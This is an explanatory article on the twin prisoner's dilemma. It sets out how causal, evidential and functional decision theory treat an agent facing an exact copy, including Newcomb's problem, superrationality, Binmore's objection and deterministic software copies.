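# Whether decision-theoretic agents can recognise that their copies will make identical decisions

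## Copies, decision rules and the twin prisoner's dilemma

The twin prisoner's dilemma is a problem in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what will follow. An agent and its exact copy sit in separate rooms. Each must choose once whether to cooperate or defect, and neither can communicate with the other or affect what it does. Because they have the same decision-making process and their rooms are alike, they will make the same choice. Philosophers have argued for more than half a century about whether knowing this gives an agent any reason to cooperate.

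The prisoner's dilemma is older than the version with twins. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker later supplied the story of two prisoners in separate cells whom a prosecutor tempts to confess. The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the twins in 1969, and later writers have described them differently. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes two people who know that they reason the same way, from the same considerations. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) describes an agent that can see that its opponent has identical source code. People rarely meet exact copies of themselves, but developers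 can duplicate an AI system's code or model weights, which is why MacDermott and colleagues think the problem matters especially for such systems.

The payoffs, as Yudkowsky and Soares give them, are these.

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | $1,000,000 each | Agent $0, copy $1,001,000 |
| **Agent defects** | Agent $1,001,000, copy $0 | $1,000 each |

*Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (Lewis 1979) gives a version with payoffs that are easier to remember. Each player can either take $1,000 or cooperate by leaving it, in which case the other player receives $1,000,000.

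### Dominance

If the copy cooperates, the agent gets $1,001,000 by defecting and $1,000,000 by cooperating. If the copy defects, the agent gets $1,000 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection strictly dominates cooperation because it pays more whatever the other player does, in this case by $1,000. The same holds for the copy. Yet if both players follow the dominance argument, each gets $1,000, when each would have received $1,000,000 if both had cooperated.

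A dominance argument works only if the columns of the decision table are independent of the rows. The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam, using a table with one column for passing and one for failing. Not studying seems to dominate, because the student has more fun without studying in either column, but the argument fails because studying changes the chance of passing. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the copy's choice is causally independent of the agent's, since nothing that happens in one room has any effect in the other. It is not probabilistically independent, because anyone who learned what the agent had done could infer what the copy had done. According to the chapter, the two main decision theories differ over which sort of independence the table must have.

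### Two kinds of expected utility

A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1. The conditional probability P(s | a) is the agent's credence in s given that a is true. It equals P(s and a) divided by P(a), if P(a) is not zero. It reflects the evidence a provides about s, whether or not a influences s. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a coin with an unknown bias. If the first toss lands heads, heads becomes more likely on the second, although the first toss does not affect the second.

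Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and in the twin case dollars can stand in for it. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the student gives passing a probability of 0.9 with study and 0.2 without, and assigns a utility of 1 to studying and passing, −8 to studying and failing, 5 to passing without study, and −2 to failing without it. Studying then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study after all.

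Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) both direct an agent to the act with the highest expected utility. They differ over how probable a state of the world is "if" the agent performs the act. Under EDT the weight is the ordinary conditional probability:

EU(a) = Σ P(s | a) × U(a, s), summed over the possible states s

In words, the agent supposes that it does in fact perform a, updates its beliefs about everything else accordingly, and works out how well it should then expect to do. Under CDT the agent uses a different weight:

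EU(a) = Σ P(s if a were done) × U(a, s), summed over the same states

Here the agent asks what act a would cause. If the act does not influence the state s, the weight on s is P(s) for every act.

The textbook chapter illustrates the two readings of "if" with an example about Germany in 1944. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, then something must have prevented their use, because nobody used them. But if Germany had had nuclear weapons in 1944, Hitler would probably have used them. EDT relies on the first kind of supposition and CDT on the second. Some versions of the causal formula use the probabilities of conditional sentences ("if I did a, then s would hold"), while others list the possible states of whatever the agent can't control and weight each by the agent's unconditional credence in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on CDT, these versions agree wherever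 their background assumptions hold.

The contrast is familiar to statisticians. In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes the evidential quantity as E(U | A = a), the average utility among agents who in fact do a, and the causal quantity as E(U(a)), the average utility if an intervention made every agent do a. An observer could estimate the first by watching similar agents choose. Estimating the second requires something like a randomised trial, as MacDermott and colleagues point out. Someone who watched many copies play the game would find that cooperators received $1,000,000 and defectors $1,000. An experimenter who set one player's choice by coin toss would find that the other player's choice did not depend on the toss.

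The verdicts can now be worked out. For an exact copy, the probability that the copy cooperates is 1 given that the agent cooperates, and 0 given that the agent defects. Under EDT, therefore, cooperating has an expected utility of 1,000,000 and defecting has 1,000, so the agent cooperates. Under CDT, let c be the agent's credence that the copy will cooperate. Cooperating has an expected utility of 1,000,000c and defecting has 1,000,000c + 1,000. The second figure is larger by 1,000 for every value of c, so the agent defects. (Functional decision theory, the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares, also leads to cooperation, on the ground that both players are running a single decision procedure.)

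EDT recommends cooperating even when the other player is far from an exact copy of the agent. Let r be the probability that the other player will choose as the agent does, whichever act the agent picks. The expected payoff is then 1,000,000r for cooperating and 1,001,000 − 1,000,000r for defecting. Cooperating has the higher expected payoff when r exceeds 0.5005, a threshold that Lewis calculated. At r = 0.8, the two payoffs are 800,000 and 201,000. The theories therefore conflict even when the other player's choice is only slightly better than a coin toss as a guide to the agent's own.

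### Newcomb's problem

Much of the literature on copies is about a different puzzle, which the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A reliable predictor has already studied the agent, and has put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would take that box alone.

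The table above shows the four possible payoffs. Taking both boxes dominates because it yields an extra $1,000 whether or not the million is there, so a CDT agent takes both. An EDT agent who is 95% confident in the predictor values the opaque box alone at $950,000 and both boxes at $51,000, and therefore takes only the opaque box. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, notes that fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus, and sides with CDT.

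Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems, one for each prisoner. In both the dilemma and Newcomb's problem, the agent can take a thousand dollars and may also receive a million, and nothing it does now affects whether it gets the million. The one apparent difference is that the million depends on a prediction in Newcomb's problem and on the other prisoner's choice in the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis first argued that the prediction need not come before the agent's choice, as long as the choice doesn't affect it. He then argued that nobody needs to make a prediction at all, because it is enough for the million to depend on some process whose result could have served as one. The obvious example is a simulation, which puts a replica of the agent in a replica of its predicament to see whether it takes the thousand. The other prisoner is such a replica, usually a rough one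 but a perfect one in the twin case, so that prisoner's choice can serve as a prediction of the agent's.

Some philosophers resist equating the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem. Neal compares a realistic prisoner's dilemma to what he calls an impersonal Newcomb problem, where the million depends on whether most people in some population take one box, and nobody has predicted what this particular agent will do. That seems a fair description of two strangers drawn from the same group. It fits an exact copy less well, since the copy's choice tracks this agent's choice and no one else's.

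### Belief, choice and concern

The twin prisoner's dilemma raises three questions that are easy to confuse: whether the agent can believe that its copy will make the same choice, whether it may take that belief into account when choosing, and whether it cares what the copy receives.

An agent can be certain that it and its copy will make the same choice without knowing what that choice will be. In MacDermott and colleagues' version of the twin prisoner's dilemma, the agent knows that one source code will produce the same policy for both players, but it can only find out what that policy does by deciding.

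An agent can believe that its copy will decide as it does without counting that belief for or against an act. Lewis thought it rational for the players to defect "no matter how certain they may be that they will decide alike". A CDT agent may be as sure of the match as anyone and still hold that it gives no reason to cooperate, because cooperating would not make the copy cooperate. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a paper on learning agents, describes a CDT agent as treating its choice as an independent intervention on the world. An EDT agent will also defect if it thinks the other player's choice has nothing to do with its own, since defecting is worth $1,000 more at r = 0.5.

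An agent that cares about its copy may cooperate without relying on their decisions matching. Suppose it values a dollar for its copy as much as a dollar for itself. Cooperating costs it $1,000 and gives the copy $1,000,000, so cooperation dominates whatever the copy does, and CDT and EDT both recommend it. With these payoffs, the same holds if the agent values the copy's dollar at anything over a tenth of a cent. The twin prisoner's dilemma therefore stipulates that each copy wants money only for itself. Neal sets a matching condition on Newcomb's problem: the participant cares only about their own money from a single episode, not about other participants or later rounds. He suspects that some of the discomfort people feel about defecting comes from a moral intuition that conflicts with this assumption.

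Proofs about programs and learning agents can establish when an agent has good grounds to expect matching decisions, but not whether that expectation should affect its choice, which is the main subject of the philosophical arguments. Experiments record what people and language models do, but cooperation has more than one explanation. Real twins cooperate more often than strangers in a prisoner's dilemma, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nothing suggests they do so by reasoning that their choices will match. They may just care about each other. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter has to ask players what they expect of their partners, observe their choices, and find a way to control for goodwill.

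*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) includes multiple-choice questions about problems like Newcomb's and measures the similarity of two agents by how often they pick the same answer. Agents that answered at random would agree about 34.1% of the time, so only a score well above that gives much reason to expect two agents to choose alike. One question describes two exact copies in a prisoner's dilemma and offers "cooperate" and "defect" as answers. A language model's answer is some evidence of whether it treats the copies' matching choices as relevant to its own decision. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do with a real copy and a real payoff, and it does not show whether the model has any concern for the copy.

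## What causal and evidential decision theory do with the match

An agent that is certain of the match gives no credence to the two outcomes in the payoff table in which the players choose differently. A CDT agent nonetheless uses the payoffs of those outcomes when it chooses. Let q be its credence that the copy will cooperate. It gives $1,001,000 a weight of q when valuing defection and $0 a weight of 1 − q when valuing cooperation, although it is sure that neither player will receive either amount. Because it uses the same q for both acts, it values defection $1,000 above cooperation, whatever q is.

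On the causal view, the match limits which pairs of choices can occur together, but the agent's act does not cause it. The copy's choice results from a program and a situation that it shares with the agent, and the agent cannot change either from its own room. A CDT agent therefore holds q fixed when it considers defecting. Gallow states the principle behind this in *Decision and foreknowledge*: an act is worth choosing only for the desirable ends that would come about if the agent chose it.

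At q = 0.01, a CDT agent values cooperating at $10,000 and defecting at $11,000. Critics reply that the $10,000 is wrong, because an agent sure of the match should expect $1,000,000 if it cooperates. A CDT agent can agree that it would expect $1,000,000 on learning that it had cooperated. But it rejects that figure as a basis for choosing, because most of the expected money comes from what its cooperation would reveal about the copy.

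The EDT threshold of 0.5005 assumes that a match is equally likely whichever act the agent performs. With an inexact copy, the agent may think a match more likely if it cooperates than if it defects, and Lewis allowed for this. Let p₁ be the probability of a match given that the agent cooperates, and p₂ the probability of a match given that it defects. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 1,000,000 × p₁, and defecting has 1,000 + 1,000,000 × (1 − p₂). Cooperating is better when

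p₁ + p₂ − 1 > 0.001

which means that the average of p₁ and p₂ must be above 0.5005.

The left-hand side of the inequality is how much more likely the copy is to cooperate if the agent cooperates than if it defects. Each percentage point of that difference is worth $10,000 to an EDT agent. Defecting earns a flat $1,000, so a tenth of a point is enough to break even. Under EDT, someone who thinks a stranger is 50.1% likely to cooperate if they cooperate themselves, and 49.9% likely if they defect, should cooperate. The threshold is this low only because one prize is so much larger than the other. In general, the threshold for the probability of a match is (1 + k)/2, where k is the smaller prize divided by the larger one. If the $1,000 became $500,000, it would rise to 0.75.

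Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a Newcomb problem, and he held that the arguments on each side are the same in both. The argument for leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem is that people who leave it usually get the million, just as the argument for cooperating with a like-minded partner is that people who cooperate usually meet with cooperation. The argument for taking both boxes is likewise the same as the argument for defecting. Lewis also used the equivalence against philosophers who dismiss Newcomb's problem as too fanciful to teach anything, since prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life".

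The equivalence does not favour either side, though. Someone who finds it obvious that one should take both boxes can infer that it is rational to defect against a copy, while someone who finds it obvious that one should cooperate with a copy can infer that it is rational to take only one box.

### Superrationality

The AI researcher Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gave the best-known argument for cooperating. He had invited twenty friends to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and was dismayed when most defected. In each pairing, two cooperators would get $3 each and two defectors $1 each, while a lone defector would get $5 and the other player nothing. Each player had nineteen partners, so each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

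Hofstadter assumes that every rational thinker must accept a valid argument. Two schoolchildren in distant counties who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, though neither influences the other. If reasoning settles what to do in the dilemma, all rational players will reach the same answer, and each can know this in advance. Either everyone then gets $57 or everyone gets $19. A rational player prefers $57 and so cooperates. Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way, rely on one another to do so, rely on one another to rely on it, and so on without end.

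Hofstadter knew that "if I cooperate, everyone will" sounds like a belief in magic, and he blamed the word "choose", which suggests that the players could pick either answer. Suppose a child has written 49 and is about to seal her answer in an envelope when she notices the mistake and changes it to 39. She revises her opinion of what the other children's envelopes contain, but she does not imagine that their answers changed when hers did. Hofstadter argued that, by the same reasoning, a player should cooperate even after the other players have sealed their choices. Lewis also thought the timing was irrelevant, but he would have defected.

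Hofstadter also considered players who randomise. If both members of a pair cooperate with the same probability x, each can expect 1 + 3x − x² dollars. This rises from $1 at x = 0 to $3 at x = 1, so certain cooperation is best. Randomising does help in another of his puzzles, where twenty people may each claim a billion dollars but a claim succeeds only if nobody else makes one. Superrational players would each roll a twenty-sided die and claim only on one chosen number, which gives each a little under a 2% chance of the prize. Exact copies could do this only if their dice fell independently. If they drew their random numbers from identical programs in identical states, they would all claim or all abstain.

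The comparison with arithmetic has a weakness. A child derives 39 from the numbers, not from how good it would be if every child wrote 39, and the agreement with other children follows. Hofstadter's player instead uses the agreement as a premise in deriving the answer. An EDT agent can reason this way because it evaluates an act partly by what the act indicates about other people, but a CDT agent cannot because it has to hold their choices fixed. The premise that all rational players will agree also leaves open what they will agree on, since universal defection satisfies it as well as universal cooperation does.

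Hofstadter's payoffs also require much more similarity than Lewis's. With payoffs of $3, $1, $5 and $0, an EDT agent should cooperate with a single partner only if the probability of a match is above 5/7, or about 71%.

### Binmore's objection

The economist Binmore (2007), in *Game Theory*, calls this kind of argument the fallacy of the twins. (Binmore, in *The Complexity of Cooperation*, a review of Robert Axelrod's book of that title, credits the psychologist Anatole Rapoport with inventing what he there names the Symmetry Fallacy.)

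Binmore argues partly from the definition of a prisoner's dilemma. The players in that game choose independently, so if their choices are correlated to any degree, they are playing some other game. He grants that the twins argument would be correct for genetically identical twins if the question were which inherited behaviour best promotes their fitness, but he says such a game has only one player.

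An agent facing its copy still has to press one of the two buttons, whatever game theorists call the game. Lewis required only that neither player affect the other, which is true of copies, and he favoured defecting without denying that the players' choices are correlated. Causalists (philosophers who accept CDT) therefore do not need this objection.

Binmore's other, more fundamental objection is to the twins argument's assumption that Bob will do whatever Alice does, whichever act she picks. Bob is rational by hypothesis, so if Alice picks the irrational act, he will not do the same. Two rational players match because each arrives at the rational answer, so a player who imagines doing something else no longer has that reason to expect a match. Binmore finds the same mistake in the claim that a voter should count the votes of everyone who thinks as she does. She may have 10,000 political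 soulmates, but whether they vote does not depend on whether she does.

This is a strong reply to Hofstadter, whose players match only because they are all rational. It is weaker when the other player is an exact copy, because the copy makes the same mistakes as the agent, so if bad reasoning leads the agent to cooperate, the copy will cooperate too. Lewis observed in a footnote that two partners may be alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality.

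Without that objection, Binmore has to argue from dominance that defecting has a higher payoff against either choice the partner might make, whatever the players know about each other. In *Why all the fuss?*, Binmore (2015) thinks this analysis is trivial and wonders why some scholars feel such a need to deny it.

### Deterministic copies

Software copies give those scholars their clearest case. Suppose the agent is a deterministic program, and its copy, in a room far away, receives exactly the same inputs. Each room has a whiteboard, and the copy writes whatever the agent writes. Offering the agent ten million dollars to make the boards differ would not help, since the copy would try the same tricks at the same moments. If the agent wants the copy to raise an arm, it can simply raise its own.

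Leslie (1991) described a similar power over a double in the other half of the universe. Someone who wants a bird killed there only has to throw a stone in the right way here. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" and thought it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". He believed Lewis had hinted at the point in 1979 without accepting how strong it was.

On this argument, an agent in the prisoner's dilemma with its copy has only two possible outcomes to choose between, because either both cooperate or both defect. Cooperating amounts to taking a million dollars, and defecting amounts to taking a thousand. An agent that thinks "even if my copy cooperates, I would do better to defect" is comparing a possible outcome with one that cannot happen. The argument does not rely on anyone rewarding irrational people or on an earlier promise by the agent, and it is equally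 good before and after the copying.

One reply is that determinism rules out more than the mixed outcomes. If this program will defect on these inputs, then mutual cooperation is impossible too. "If the agent had cooperated, its copy would have cooperated" and "if the agent had cooperated, its copy would still have defected" then both start from an impossibility, and logic alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

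Defenders of cooperation can answer that the agent does not know what its program will do until it has decided, and that a deterministic agent cannot deliberate without treating more than one act as open. Many philosophers already hold that people choose freely even if the past determines what they will do. On that view, an agent can settle a future that was in one sense already settled. The defender adds that the agent can, in the same sense, settle what its program was always going to output, both in its own room and in the other.

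A causalist will resist this addition. When someone decides to make a sandwich, the sandwich comes about by way of the decision. The copy's act does not come about by way of the agent's decision. Both result from a program that somebody duplicated beforehand. "Control" is also an awkward word for the relation, since the copy controls the agent to exactly the same degree. (Functional decision theory avoids the awkwardness by treating the shared program's output as the thing the agent chooses.)

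The case for cooperating still holds if the copy is slightly imperfect. If the players wear different coloured hats, or if the copying introduced small errors, they might write different things on their whiteboards and still press the same button. A light that shows one player that the other has already chosen is a more serious problem, because this difference in inputs might lead that player to think "it's too late to matter" and defect.

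### Predicting one's own choice

While deliberating, an agent may form a view about what it will do. If it is certain that its copy will match it, its credence q that the copy will cooperate must equal its credence s that it will cooperate itself. For a less exact copy, q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − s), where p is the probability of a match whichever act the agent performs. A CDT agent's expectation about its copy therefore changes with its expectation about its own act. The figures for an exact copy are as follows.

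| Credence that it will cooperate | Value of cooperating under CDT | Value of defecting under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.1 | $100,000 | $101,000 |
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 |

As the agent leans towards defecting, it becomes more confident that the copy will defect too, but it never gains a reason to cooperate instead. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, describes the same pattern in Newcomb's problem, where the values of taking one box and taking both change together, with a constant difference between them. By the end of its deliberation, the agent is sure that the copy will defect, expects $1,000, and believes that it would have got nothing by cooperating.

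Self-prediction causes much more trouble for CDT in other problems. In Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in 1978, a traveller must go to Damascus or Aleppo, and Death has already written the name of one city in an appointment book that reliably matches the traveller's choice. The more confident the traveller becomes of going to one city, the better the other looks.

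A CDT agent's initial inclination can also reinforce itself. Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf devised a puzzle in which anyone who pushes a button gets $100 for certain, while those who refrain get $1,000 each if nobody pushes and nothing if somebody does. Against a single exact copy, a CDT agent values refraining at $1,000 times its credence that it will itself refrain, so it prefers to refrain if that credence is above 0.1 and to push if it is below. What the agent does may depend on what it expected of itself at the start. An EDT agent that is sure of the match compares $1,000 with $100 and refrains.

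Fusco favours a test called ratifiability. An act passes if, as the agent's credence that it will perform the act approaches 1, the act is worth at least as much to the agent as any alternative. In Wolf's puzzle with an exact copy, refraining and pushing both pass. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, only defecting passes, because an agent certain that it would cooperate would value cooperating at $1,000,000 and defecting at $1,001,000.

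Ellery Eells and Richard Jeffrey argued that an EDT agent with enough self-knowledge should, like a CDT agent, take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Huttegger (2023) explains this argument, known as the metatickle defence, in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose a common cause influences both the agent's act and the predictor's forecast. Eells assumed that if the agent is rational, this cause can influence its act only through its beliefs and desires. Once the agent knows its beliefs and desires, the act provides no further evidence about the boxes, so EDT and CDT recommend the same choice. Brian Skyrms later showed that the kind of deliberation Eells and Jeffrey had in mind does not reliably make the two theories agree. Huttegger offers models in which they agree more widely, and finds that they conflict only when an agent expects not to be fully effective as an agent.

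An exact copy is a hard case for the metatickle defence. Suppose the agent knows that it is inclined to defect but that its finger might slip and press the other button. A predictor who had studied only the agent's beliefs and desires would not foresee the slip. An exact copy in an identical room would slip too, so the agent's act would still be evidence about the copy's act, even after the agent had accounted for everything it knew about its own mind.

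### Determinism and foreknowledge

Arif Ahmed and Adam Elga have used determinism to argue generally against CDT, and Fusco's paper is a reply to them. Elga's version uses two bets. The agent is confident that a certain deterministic theory, D, gives the true laws of nature. In the first bet, the agent wins a sum of money by raising its hand if D is true, or by keeping its hand down if D is false. Raising the hand seems right. The second bet is a Newcomb problem. Let H be the proposition that the past was such that, under D, the agent raises its hand. The agent receives a large prize if H is true, and a small bonus if it keeps its hand down. A CDT agent takes the bonus, because it can't influence the past.

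Elga proved that an agent cannot reach both verdicts from one set of probabilities if it gives no weight to impossible combinations. On the supposition that the agent raises its hand, let a be the probability that D and H are both true, and b the probability that H is true and D false. D cannot be true without H on this supposition. On the supposition that the agent keeps its hand down, let d be the probability that H is true and D false, and f the probability that both are false. D and H cannot both be true on this supposition. The first verdict requires that a > d + f. The second requires that a + b ≤ d if it is to hold for every bonus, however small. The first inequality implies that a > d and the second that a ≤ d, so they cannot both hold.

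The difficulty resembles the one about copies. D links the agent's act to the past much as a shared program links the agent's act to its copy's act. Elga's impossible combinations correspond to the outcomes in which the copies act differently.

Fusco accepts the proof but denies that it refutes CDT. An agent may approach both bets with the same credences, but the prizes change what it expects itself to do, and therefore what it believes about the past. It becomes confident that it will raise its hand when it faces the first bet, and that it won't when it faces the second. By the time it acts, it is using different probabilities in the two problems, so the contradiction does not arise. If someone offers both bets together, the payoffs add up and the agent faces a third problem. If $2,000 depends on the laws and the bonus is $1,000, Fusco's causalist can raise its hand. If only $100 depends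 on the laws, it keeps its hand down and takes the bonus.

James Joyce, another causalist, has a shorter answer, which Fusco discusses. He argues that if D is true, one of the agent's two options was never really available, so the agent should attend only to the possibility that D is false. This would hardly help an agent that knew it was a deterministic program, since it would have no possibilities left to consider. Fusco's approach can advise an agent that is certain of determinism, but it assumes that an agent should ignore correlations for which its act is not responsible, and defenders of cooperation between copies reject that assumption.

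Gallow tries to explain why rejecting causal decision theory (CDT) is tempting. In one example, two boxes have identical contents. Each holds $100 if a predictor foresaw that the agent would take the left box, and $10 if it foresaw the right. The agent is certain that the prediction is accurate. An agent following evidential decision theory (EDT) insists on the left box and would pay up to $90 for it, while a CDT agent is indifferent. Gallow grants that taking the left box seems right, but attributes this to a confusion. The agent controls what it will have reason to believe about the boxes, and mistakes this for control over what is in them. A friend who could see inside would see no point in paying to take one box rather than the other.

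Gallow argues that knowledge of the future raises no new difficulty for CDT. Suppose there are two gifts on Christmas Eve, one for a child and one for her sister. One contains a toy and the other contains coal. An oracle who perceives the future tells the child that the gift she will put a sticker on contains the toy. The child now knows that her act will match the contents of the gifts, much as an agent knows that its act will match its copy's. If she put the sticker on her own gift, she could conclude that she was getting the toy. But Santa has already packed the gifts, so where she puts the sticker has no effect on which one contains the toy.

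The well-informed friend test gives a less clear result with exact copies. An observer who could see the copy's choice would always see that the agent stood to gain $1,000 by defecting. But the observer would also know what the agent was going to do, and passing on the advice would give the agent an input that its copy lacked. Gallow's diagnosis explains how cooperation could seem rational without being so. An evidentialist can accept that such confusion is possible but deny being confused, and Gallow expects that some people will not be persuaded.

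### Which agents end up richer

When agents play against their exact copies, EDT agents each leave with $1,000,000, while CDT agents each leave with $1,000. Defenders of cooperation ask how a decision theory can be rational if it reliably leaves the people who follow it so much poorer.

Causalists answer that the two groups faced different options. Each EDT agent had a partner who was going to cooperate, so it could have had $1,001,000 but took $1,000,000. Each CDT agent had a partner who was going to defect, so it could have had $1,000 or nothing, and it took the $1,000, the most anyone in its place could have got. Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011) quotes Lewis on the same dispute about Newcomb's problem. Lewis thought that two-boxers could consistently go on thinking it proves nothing that one-boxers are "richly pre-rewarded", and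 that one-boxers could consistently go on disagreeing. He called the debate "hopelessly deadlocked".

The causalist answer is more convincing in cases with a predictor than in the twin prisoner's dilemma. If a rich eccentric gave money to everyone disposed to act foolishly, sensible people would be poorer, but nobody would conclude that they should have been fools. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, no outsider rewards anyone for a disposition. A CDT agent has poor options because its partner defects, and its partner defects because of the same reasoning that the agent follows and endorses, so the agent can hardly blame its low payoff on being unlucky in its partner.

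Causalists can still point out that a CDT agent does better than an EDT agent when the two play each other and the EDT agent wrongly believes it has met its copy. The EDT agent cooperates and gets nothing, while the CDT agent defects and gets $1,001,000. For any given choice by the partner, defectors get $1,000 more than cooperators. But when agents play exact copies of themselves, cooperators get $999,000 more than defectors.

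Defenders of cooperation prefer to compare agents that all have exact copies, because such an agent cannot act differently and still have a partner that acts as before. Causalists prefer to hold the partner's choice fixed, because the agent does not affect it. Each side's reasons for its preference are the ones it already had for cooperating or defecting, so neither side gains a new argument from the money. A CDT agent can agree that it would have been better off as a cooperator, and that it would have had reason to bind itself to cooperate before anyone copied it, and still maintain that it is right to defect now.

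Price hopes to end the deadlock by revising the concept of causation. He proposes that part of what makes a relation causal is that an agent's beliefs about it constrain the conditional credences the agent uses when choosing. In the most extreme versions of Newcomb's problem, where the link between act and prediction seems supernatural, he would say that causation itself works strangely, and he recommends taking one box. In more realistic versions he sides with the causalists, and thinks evidentialists should too. If an exact deterministic copy belongs with the extreme cases, the agent's act would count as a cause of the copy's, and CDT would recommend cooperating. Price expects specialists on both sides to suspect a verbal trick. That suspicion is especially natural in the case of copies, because nothing passes from one room to the other.

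## Treating copies as one computation, and when their decisions really match

Defenders of functional decision theory (FDT) agree with causalists that nothing passes from one room to the other, but they disagree about what the agent is choosing. A CDT agent chooses a physical act in one room, whereas an FDT agent regards itself as carrying out a mathematical function that turns beliefs and goals into acts, and it chooses that function's output. If the players in both rooms carry out the same function with the same inputs, they both act on the same single output.

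Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its copy to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both adding 6288 and 1048. Anyone who sees 7336 on one display can be fairly sure the other shows the same, even though neither calculator affects the other and their circuits may differ. On this view, asking what the agent would gain by defecting while its copy cooperated is like asking what would happen if two working calculators gave 3159 and 7336 for the same sum.

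### Setting the output of one function

An FDT agent first works out where its function's output has effects. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, these places are the agent's own room and its copy's. The agent then compares the results of each possible output. If the function returns "cooperate", both players cooperate and the agent gets $1,000,000. If it returns "defect", both defect and the agent gets $1,000. The agent prefers the million, so the function returns "cooperate". The agent doesn't consider the payoffs of $1,001,000 and $0, because no single output would produce them.

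In symbols, CDT and FDT look very similar:

CDT: choose the act a with the highest E(U | do(act = a))

FDT: choose the output a with the highest E(U | do(f(x) = a))

E(U | …) is the expected utility, supposing what follows the bar. The computer scientist Judea Pearl uses "do" for an intervention, which sets a variable to a value regardless of what would normally determine it and recalculates only the variables that depend on it. In the FDT formula, f is the agent's decision function and x is its input.

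A causal graph shows where the two interventions differ. Such a graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effect. MacDermott and colleagues add nodes for the mechanisms by which variables get their values, and the mechanism behind a player's choice is its policy. A CDT agent sees the twin prisoner's dilemma as two branches growing from one source code:

source code → agent's policy → agent's choice → payoff

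source code → copy's policy → copy's choice → payoff

When this agent intervenes on its own choice, it cuts the arrow from its policy to that choice. It therefore can't infer anything about the source code or the copy from the supposition that it cooperates. A version of CDT that selects policies rather than acts still defects, because the copy's policy is on the other branch and isn't affected when the agent intervenes on its own.

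An FDT agent draws an arrow from its own policy to the copy's:

agent's policy → agent's choice → payoff

agent's policy → copy's policy → copy's choice → payoff

MacDermott and colleagues trace the new arrow, which does not represent a physical influence, to an ambiguity in what it means to change a policy. On the physical reading, which CDT uses, someone tampers with the compiled program in one room and the copy's program stays the same. On the logical reading, which FDT uses, the source code compiles into something different everywhere, so both programs change. The copy could draw the same graph with itself at the start, since neither player has priority over the other.

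An FDT agent that understands all this will be nearly certain that both players will cooperate. However confident it becomes, this gives it no reason to defect. It could gain the extra $1,000 only by defecting while the copy cooperates, but to imagine defecting, it has to imagine the function returning "defect", and then the copy defects too.

EDT also recommends cooperating with an exact copy, but an EDT agent considers every correlation between its act and the world. An FDT agent considers only those that come from the effects of its act or from its function's output. It would ignore a correlation like the one between a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo that both happen to be pink, because repainting one would not change the other, however well one's colour predicts the other's.

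Yudkowsky and Soares show how the extra correlations can mislead an EDT agent. In their example, an agent can take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make it do the opposite of what it otherwise would, and then it will need a $1,000 medical check. An EDT agent that believes it almost always takes the $1 will do so, because taking the $100 would be strong evidence of a ray. An FDT agent takes the $100, because its function's output doesn't affect whether a ray strikes. Policy correlation is therefore not enough for cooperation under FDT. The agent needs logical dependence, which means that both players' choices follow from one computation.

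### Timeless and updateless decision theory

FDT grew out of timeless decision theory and updateless decision theory (UDT). In timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky suggested that an agent should choose as if it were determining the output of an abstract computation. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, credit this idea to him and, independently, to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn. Wei Dai's UDT, from 2009, combines this idea with the view that an agent should choose a complete policy, which assigns an act to every possible observation, without first updating on what it has observed.

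MacDermott and colleagues classify FDT as updateless too. They think FDT and UDT are meant to rely on the same kind of dependence, though neither is formally defined precisely enough to compare them exactly. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the players observe nothing that bears on their choice, so only how a theory treats the shared computation matters.

Even people sympathetic to these ideas disagree about FDT's standing. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* describes FDT as a variant of UDT from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares worked. It suggests that the institute might have interested more academic philosophers by presenting this line of thought as a source of new puzzles instead of a clear advance.

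### Supposing that the function returns something else

A deterministic function has only one output for a given input. Topper (2020) points out in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* that if f(x) = b, an agent evaluating c has to ask what would happen if f(x) = c, even though f(x) = c is logically impossible. That the agent does not yet know its own output does not settle what else would be true if the function returned c.

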